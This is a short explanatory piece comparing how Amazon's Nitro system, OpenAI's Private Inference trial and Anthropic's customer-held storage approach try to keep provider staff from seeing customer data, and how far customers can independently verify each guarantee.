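Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that Amazon designed its cloud's Nitro system to prevent its own staff from accessing customers' machines, and wrote this guarantee into its terms of service. A third party then reviewed the design. Customers can read the review and sue if Amazon breaks the contract, but they can't test for themselves whether staff are kept out.

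On 25 November 2026, OpenAI began testing Private Inference, which offers customers something closer to direct evidence, with a small group of businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and answers stay encrypted during processing, inside isolated hardware that customers can verify independently. The data can't literally stay encrypted throughout processing, because an inference engine has to work on plain data. The usefulness of the independent verification will depend on whether OpenAI publishes code or reference values. If it publishes neither, customers could confirm only that the hardware is genuine and that the software is the version OpenAI approved.

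OpenAI's wider privacy plan includes automated safety reviews that let its staff work without seeing the content, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The review software has to read every prompt it checks. If it runs outside the attested environment, or if nobody outside OpenAI can inspect it, customers have to trust it as much as they trust the inference engine.

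Anthropic announced a different approach in September. 凤凰网 reports that the approach stores customers' data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys, and sends any warnings from automated monitoring directly to the customer. Customers therefore control the stored copies and can check the storage settings and access logs. But they can't use this approach to verify which software reads a prompt while Anthropic's servers are answering it.
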